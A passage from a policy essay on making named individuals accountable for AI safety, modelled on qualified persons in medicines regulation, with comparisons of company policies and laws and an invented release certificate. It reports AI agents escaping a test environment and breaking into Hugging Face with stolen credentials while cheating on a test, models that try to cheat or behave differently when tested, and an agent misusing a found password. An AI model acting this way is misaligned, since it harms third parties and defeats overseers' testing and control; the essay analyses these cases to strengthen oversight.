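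The closest parallel in AI is China's register of algorithms. Providers of services that are open to the public and could influence opinion, including most chatbots, must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration and give details of a person responsible for algorithm security.

None of these rules gives the officer a veto over a model. They also deal more with leaks, attacks and unlawful content than with the dangers Anthropic's officer has to consider, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Even so, China shows that a state can make AI developers register a named officer and can punish individuals. The laws alone don't show whether these requirements have made its developers any safer.

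### The White House Accord

The newest American commitments provide for teams and auditors. President Donald Trump published them on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though later reports replace xAI with SpaceX, which had bought it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

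The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for reviews by the companies' boards.

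Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the control standards are due, so an auditor can start by examining what a company already does but will have little to measure it against.

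The auditors will depend on the companies for their fees, much as financial auditors do. Under the reported terms, no individual has to sign a certificate or answer to the government. The accord could still matter for employees, because a good audit requires them to tell outsiders what is going wrong. Doing so can be risky, as a dispute at OpenAI shows.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

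On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of the violations.

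The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

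Chan's report doesn't settle who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more eagerly against someone who has embarrassed it. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

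The case is better evidence about protection for researchers than about motive. OpenAI investigated, reached a conclusion and dismissed the researchers before any court or regulator had looked at the dispute. They may still have legal claims, but it is not clear that SB 53 would help them. The law protects a researcher in San Francisco who believes that a gap in monitoring poses a catastrophic risk and reports it to the attorney general, a federal agency or a manager with authority over them. METR, a private organisation, is not on that list, even when the developer has asked it to investigate.

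Anthropic's policy might not have settled such a case either. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of sensitive information, which is a confidentiality matter. A researcher who is free to criticise a model may still be barred from showing an evaluator the internal log that supports the criticism.

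A QPPV is in a stronger position, at least on paper, because official guidance makes informing regulators part of the job. Korbak thought he had a similar task, but he could pass to METR only what the company's rules allowed.

### How the arrangements compare

The break-in at Hugging Face began in a testing environment, so a power to block public releases would not have prevented it. The table therefore also notes where a company's arrangements include power over internal use. "None specific" means that the role itself carries no penalty or protection, though general criminal, company and employment law still applies.

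| Role or rule | Must it be a named person? | Qualification required by law? | Known to a regulator? | Power to stop | Personal penalty | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP | Yes | Yes, a degree and experience | Yes, checked in advance | Yes, each batch | Varies by country, up to prison | None specific; whistleblower law |
| QPPV | Yes | Yes, but in general terms | Yes | No, but can contact regulators | Mostly none specific | None specific; whistleblower law |
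| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, under company policy | No | No duty to register | Release and internal use, jointly with the chief executive | None specific | Policy protects staff who report breaches, but sets no limits on removing the officer |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Has a named chair | No | Yes, California's attorney general | Yes, can delay or halt a release | None specific | Chair is outside management |
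| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | No | No | No duty to register | Yes, a release | None specific | None specific |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No, signatories allocate roles | No | AI Office sees how signatories allocate roles | Given to no individual | No, the company pays | Whistleblower law |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Given to no individual | No, the company pays | Yes, for safety staff who report to listed recipients |
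| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Only the company and its main owners | Given to no individual | No, the company pays | General state whistleblower law |
| China's network and data laws | Yes | Yes, for officers in charge of important data | Yes, for personal data officers | No | Yes, fines and bans for those directly responsible | Important-data officers may report directly to authorities |
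| White House Accord | No, teams and auditors | No | No individual has to register | Given to no individual | No | None specific |

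## Could a qualified person work at an AI developer?

Most proposals to make somebody liable for dangerous AI are less than two years old, and several respond to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. None is modelled on the QP or the QPPV. Their supporters mainly want to settle who pays or goes to prison after a disaster, whereas a QP can stop a product before it reaches anyone.

### Who would be liable

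*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new crime for companies. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe, a former lawyer, borrowed this structure from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. He concedes that such offences rarely lead to convictions, but the aim is to change how companies behave.

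The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation for American states, has no such defence. Only AI companies would owe damages, but they would owe them even if they had been careful, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The rule would apply only to the largest models and only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The July break-in killed nobody and probably fell well short of this threshold.

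Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the same institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that lawsuits take years and end in fines too small to matter to these companies. He therefore also wants executives to be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of systems that lack one of these properties could get a safe harbour, meaning they would be liable only if they were at fault.

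A bill in the US Senate may also apply to executives. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agents could hack, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Murphy said executives could go to prison.

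Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a supplements company and invests in Anthropic and xAI, supports personal consequences for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund safety teams or hide problems. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that personal liability made the company look for risks that were not on any checklist. This is one founder's memory of a successful business, so it is weak evidence about AI developers. But Tsetis supports the idea even though those investments could lose value if it became law.

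In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says he thinks prosecutors already have the laws they need. Slabe disagrees, because company crimes generally require a human with a guilty mind and an AI agent is not an employee. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also found that existing law may have no clear answer.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) base their proposals for safety documentation and accountability at AI developers on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. The nearest thing to a named role comes from finance, where British regulators once asked whether AI needed its own named responsibility under the senior managers regime. Most of the feedback was against it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and the question concerned financial firms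 that use AI. Writers on the QP who discuss AI, such as Stassen (2025) in *The European Qualified Person*, are similarly interested in QPs who work with AI in medicines factories.

### What would count as a batch?

Since nobody has proposed a QP for AI developers, the transfer of the role that follows is inference from the medicines rules.

A QP checks every batch because two batches of the same medicine can differ. Copies of an AI model are identical files, so checking each one would be pointless. The danger comes from the model's design. A public authority assesses a medicine's design before it grants a marketing authorisation, but a certifier at an AI developer would have no such approval to rely on. They would have to judge whether the model is safe enough as well as whether the company followed its procedures, which is a much harder job than a QP's.

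The law would also have to define the moment that needs a signature.

| Possible "batch" | What a certifier could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Security, the sealing of test environments and the plan for stopping the run | There is no finished model to test |
| Internal use | Tests of an early version and the list of systems it can reach | Staff want to use the model at once, and outsiders see little |
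| A public release | The finished model together with its safeguards | Harm may already have happened |
| An update | What has changed and whether the old test results still apply | There may be hundreds a year |

A batch is probably best defined as a particular model with particular safeguards and particular access. A model that only answers questions would be one batch, and the same model with a web browser and a company's passwords would be another. This definition covers both internal use and public release, including the common case in which a company gives an unchanged model more to do. The conditions under which training runs take place would need separate approval.

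The certifier should sign only for updates that could affect safety. If a company makes three small changes every working day, it makes 660 a year, and certifying them all at two hours each would take 1,320 hours. Somebody outside the product team would have to decide which updates qualify, since the product team has an interest in calling a change small.

### What would the certifier certify against?

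A QP certifies against GMP and the marketing authorisation. AI has no settled counterpart to either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies have much in common, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it. A certificate against such a policy would confirm that the company had followed it, even if the policy was weak.

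Governments have not set the standards a qualified person would need to certify a model. In a review of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the measurement methods, thresholds and institutions needed to assess models mostly do not exist yet. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly holds back new models "based on unspecified criteria". Nobody can certify that a model meets unpublished criteria. ARI wants federal law to set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework, and a certifier would need standards like these.

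A safety case could serve as the specification for one model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case covers one particular use of a model, and that developers can write one for internal deployment too. This scope fits the definition of a batch above. But the developer writes the safety case, so a certifier who checks it still needs some limits that the developer did not choose.

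Dividing the standard in two would help. Legislators could write the part about process now, requiring the company to test the same version it releases, seal its test environments, keep complete records and investigate every failed test. The limits on what a model may do would take longer, and a regulator would have to approve them, much as it approves a medicine's specification. Until then, an honest certificate would state that the company set the limits itself.

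### Who would qualify, and who could suspend them?

No single degree covers the work, because a certifier needs to understand machine learning, statistics and computer security, and some tests also require a biologist. The QPPV's rule fits better than the QP's, because it lets a person rely on documented help from experts in fields they do not know. Two years of testing models would be a reasonable minimum of experience, with at least part of that time spent outside the company whose models the person will certify. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks already has a heading for qualified evaluation teams, so the idea that testers need qualifications would not surprise developers.

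A practical examination could assess candidates better than a list of required subjects. Examiners could give each candidate a release file with ten planted errors, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model, and count how many the candidate finds. QPs and QPPVs take no such examination, but it would measure something close to the judgment the job requires.

In the EU, the company could keep the register of certificates and the AI Office could inspect it. The register should also record refusals and the reasons for them, which EU medicines law does not require. If a company asked another certifier to sign for a model that a colleague had refused, the AI Office would see both decisions. The AI Act currently allows the Commission to fine providers, so EU legislators would have to create a power to suspend an individual.

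The United States has no obvious agency to license qualified persons at AI developers. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would in effect give only the Commerce Department the power to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An agency with that power could also license the person who signs for the model. But suspending a company's only certifier would halt all its releases, so each company should have at least two, and a suspended certifier should get a hearing within days.

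### An invented example: a release certificate

A hypothetical developer in Paris wants to release a model that writes software and uses a web browser on its own. The law requires a certificate, and one of the company's two registered certifiers, a former security tester, takes on the case.

Under rules modelled on Annex 16, the certifier must personally ensure that their registration covers this type of release, that the certificate is in the register, and that the company has met its other legal duties, such as reporting incidents from the training period. They may delegate the remaining checks but stay responsible for them.

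| Subject | What must be true before the certifier signs | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The files that testers examined are the files customers will use | Release engineers |
| Training | Records are complete, and the team has investigated unexpected behaviour | Training team |
| Dangerous abilities | Results on biological weapons and cyberattacks are within the approved limits | Internal testers and an outside evaluator |
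| Safeguards | The model gives a dangerous answer to at most 10 of 2,000 forbidden requests | Testers who did not build the safeguards |
| Test environments | Logs show that no agent got out, and someone has tried to break the seal | Security team |
| Internal use | The company has dealt with every incident since staff began using the model | Incident officer |
| After release | Monitoring works, and the company can cut off access within an hour | Operations team |

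The safeguards test fails. The model gives a dangerous answer to 14 of the 2,000 requests, and the certifier holds the release.

Investigators find that 400 of the requests went to servers where the safety filter was off. Ten of the 14 dangerous answers came from those servers. The testers had departed from the approved method without knowing it, so under a deviation rule like the one in Annex 16, the certifier can still approve the model if the model meets its limit. Engineers change the servers to reject all requests when the filter is off. The certifier has them make the same change on the servers that customers will use, where the fault would have done more damage.

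The testers then run 2,000 new requests, because the engineers have seen the old ones and could have fixed the model's answers to only those. The model gives five dangerous answers. Adding the four from the 1,600 valid requests in the original test makes 9 in 3,600, or 0.25 per cent, against a limit of 0.5 per cent. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, the chance of seeing nine or fewer would be about 1.5 per cent. The certifier signs the certificate and describes the deviation on it.

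If all 14 dangerous answers had come from servers with the filter on, the deviation rule would not have helped. The company would have had to improve the safeguards and submit a new version. It could not have repeated the test until the model passed, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.7 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of passing one test by luck, but a 62 per cent chance of passing at least one of five.

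The certifier still has to take a good deal on trust, because an AI model, unlike a tablet, may behave differently when it is being tested. Slabe cites a METR report which found that frontier models routinely try to cheat. A low failure rate in tests is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about a medicine.

Three weeks after the release, a logistics company reports that an agent running on the model found a password in a shared folder and used it to log in to a supplier's server. The agent changed nothing there. The developer's incident officer, whose job resembles the QPPV's, has staff search the logs the same day, and they find six similar cases.

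The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not apply. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, the Act's definition requires an outcome such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose. But a QPPV also has to pass on any other relevant information, and the same duty would cover this case. The officer therefore has to inform the AI Office, and does so on the second day. The engineers' fix changes the safeguards, so it needs its own certificate.

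### Harm before release

In July 2026, agents whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. According to Slabe's summary, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed. They came from test environments that its staff had failed to seal because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure.

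A certifier who approved test conditions as well as public releases might have prevented some of this, but only if they had checked more than a statement that the environment was sealed. The people at Anthropic who misunderstood the arrangement would presumably have signed such a statement in good faith. A QP who reads a tidy audit report has the same problem. To address this, the invented certificate requires someone outside the team to try to get out of the environment before the test begins.

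The incident is also a reason to have an incident officer. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers that rational for a smaller company, but cites a legal analysis that found the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the break-in. OpenAI did disclose it, but under a QPPV-style rule the public would not have to depend on the company's willingness to do so.

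### Other objections

Critics could object that a signature means little without agreed tests. The trade magazine PharmTech (2026) describes how companies manage variation in people's judgment under GMP by defining responsibilities, training people for them, monitoring their performance and giving a named person the authority to decide. These practices reasonably address worries about judgment, but they do not supply missing measurements. QPs certified valsartan in good faith because nobody had set a limit for the impurity. The objection therefore rules out a certificate that a model is "safe", but not one that confirms which tests the company ran, on which version and with what results.

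Finding enough experts would be easier than finding independent ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten American companies that produce frontier systems. With three certifiers each, they would need 15 to 30 people, while the European QP Association alone has almost 1,800 members. But most candidates would come from the developers themselves, and many would own shares in them. If a certifier holds $5 million in shares and a successful release raises the price by 2 per cent, the certifier gains $100,000 by signing. A ban on owning shares in any AI developer would remove that motive, although it would also put off some of the best candidates.

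A certifier could also become a scapegoat. An executive could refuse to pay for more testers, press for a signature and blame the certifier when something goes wrong. The register could make this harder if it also listed the certifier's requests for staff and time, and who refused them. Tsetis's list of punishable conduct includes underfunding safety teams and ignoring their warnings, so whoever refused the funding could be personally liable. The certifier would also need the protection against dismissal that EU law gives data protection officers, because an employer can dismiss someone long before a court considers the dispute, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed.

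Liability may also make people less willing to write things down. An engineer who worries that an email could end up in court may mention a problem only in person, or not at all. Kierans and colleagues draw a related warning about "strategic overlooking" of risks from the Fukushima nuclear accident, and propose letting good documentation reduce a developer's liability. Slabe's proposal would also encourage documentation, because a company without records could hardly prove that it took precautions.

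Neither of these helps an individual who may be convicted on their own notes. A better law would punish certifiers for concealment and false certificates rather than honest mistakes, and would keep prosecutors from using an incident report against a person who filed it promptly. If leaders are liable only for what they know, as in Tsetis's version, they have a reason not to ask. The Hawley–Murphy bill avoids this for developers by also covering what they should have known.

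Companies might move the role to a country with a more lenient regulator. EU medicines law deals with this by requiring the QPPV, and soon the QP, to live in the EU, and by barring the sale of uncertified batches. The same rules could work for AI sold in Europe. But a certifier in Dublin who signs for a model that colleagues trained and tested in San Francisco would be in the position of a QP at an importer, inspecting files rather than the place where the work was done. The EU also could not use a ban on sales to control a model that its developer uses only in California, so the United States would need its own rule for that case.

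The last problem is that regulators may be unable to check the certifier's work, although they do not have to repeat all of it. If a careless certifier has wrongly ticked 10 per cent of the checks, an inspector who repeats 20 of them at random has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one error. Spot checks work for questions such as whether the testers examined the right files, but they work badly for judging whether a safety case is convincing, which needs people as capable as the developer's own staff. Baker also doubts that oversight by the Trump administration's appointees would be better than none. A certifier would not solve that, because officials would still have to license the certifier and read the incident reports.

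### Three designs, auditors and embedded evaluators

The QP, the QPPV and the senior managers regime suggest three designs for AI developers. A release certifier would sign before a model goes into use. An incident officer would collect and report problems afterwards, including problems in tests and internal use. A senior executive would be personally liable for how much money and staff safety work gets.

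The main alternatives to a qualified person are outside auditors, who visit, examine records and report, and embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for an outside organisation. The assessments in the table are inferences from the cases in medicines and finance, because no AI developer has tried the three designs with legal force.

| Arrangement | Can they stop a model? | What they need in order to work | How they would probably fail |
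|---|---|---|---|
| Release certifier | Yes, by not signing | Published limits, a ban on uncertified use and protection from dismissal | They rely on reports that nobody has checked |
| Incident officer | No, but they can alert the regulator | All the logs, a broad definition of an incident and a regulator who responds | They hear about the problem too late |
| Liable senior executive | Yes, as the person in charge | A written list of responsibilities and prosecutors who can prove a breach | They delegate the work and claim ignorance |
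| Outside auditor | No | A standard to audit against and fees that do not depend on the result | They see only what the company has prepared |
| Embedded evaluator | No, unless the government acts on what they find | Access like an employee's and freedom to talk to the regulator | They grow too close to their colleagues or lose access |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed recent plan for evaluators, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the plan's five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine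 the models. Evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices. A speed limit, possibly a waiting period, would keep a much stronger model from immediately helping to build its successor. The law would also moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

In Amodei's plan, evaluators gather the knowledge and the government has the power to stop a model from being released or used internally, whereas a QP has both the knowledge and the power. Dividing the roles has a clear advantage, because neither the evaluator nor the official is paid by the developer. The disadvantage is that Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary decisions, and this could take weeks while the company goes on using the model. If a certifier had to approve the model first, the company couldn't release it or start using it until they did. A waiting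 period also holds a model back by default, and it doesn't require a named person. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later ones.

None of the principles in Stanton's account makes an individual liable. Amodei argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since one careless company is enough to endanger the public. Karpf had raised that concern about Amodei's earlier essay in September, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The same doubt applies to a certifier the developer hires and pays.

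An evaluator and a certifier could make up for each other's weaknesses. A certifier who doubts a report could ask the evaluator what happened in the laboratory at the time, and an evaluator with a serious concern could take it to the certifier, whose signature the company needs. If they disagreed about a model, the regulator would have a good reason to look at it first.

The liable executive is the hardest design to get right. A prosecutor would have to show what the executive should have done differently, which is difficult before anyone has agreed on what adequate testing is. Legislators can pass severe laws of this kind. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which officers face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence causes a death. A written list of responsibilities would be an easier start, and the registered certifier's unanswered requests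 would later provide evidence.

An incident officer would be the easiest role to introduce, because developers already have to report some incidents in California and the EU. Legislators would mainly need to require a named officer, widen the definition of an incident to include near misses, and give the officer the right to see the logs. A release certifier has to wait until limits are published, at least for the part of the certificate that covers the model itself.

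Any of these designs would face political obstacles in the United States. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they pass. The EU could act on its own, but only on models that developers want to sell or use there.
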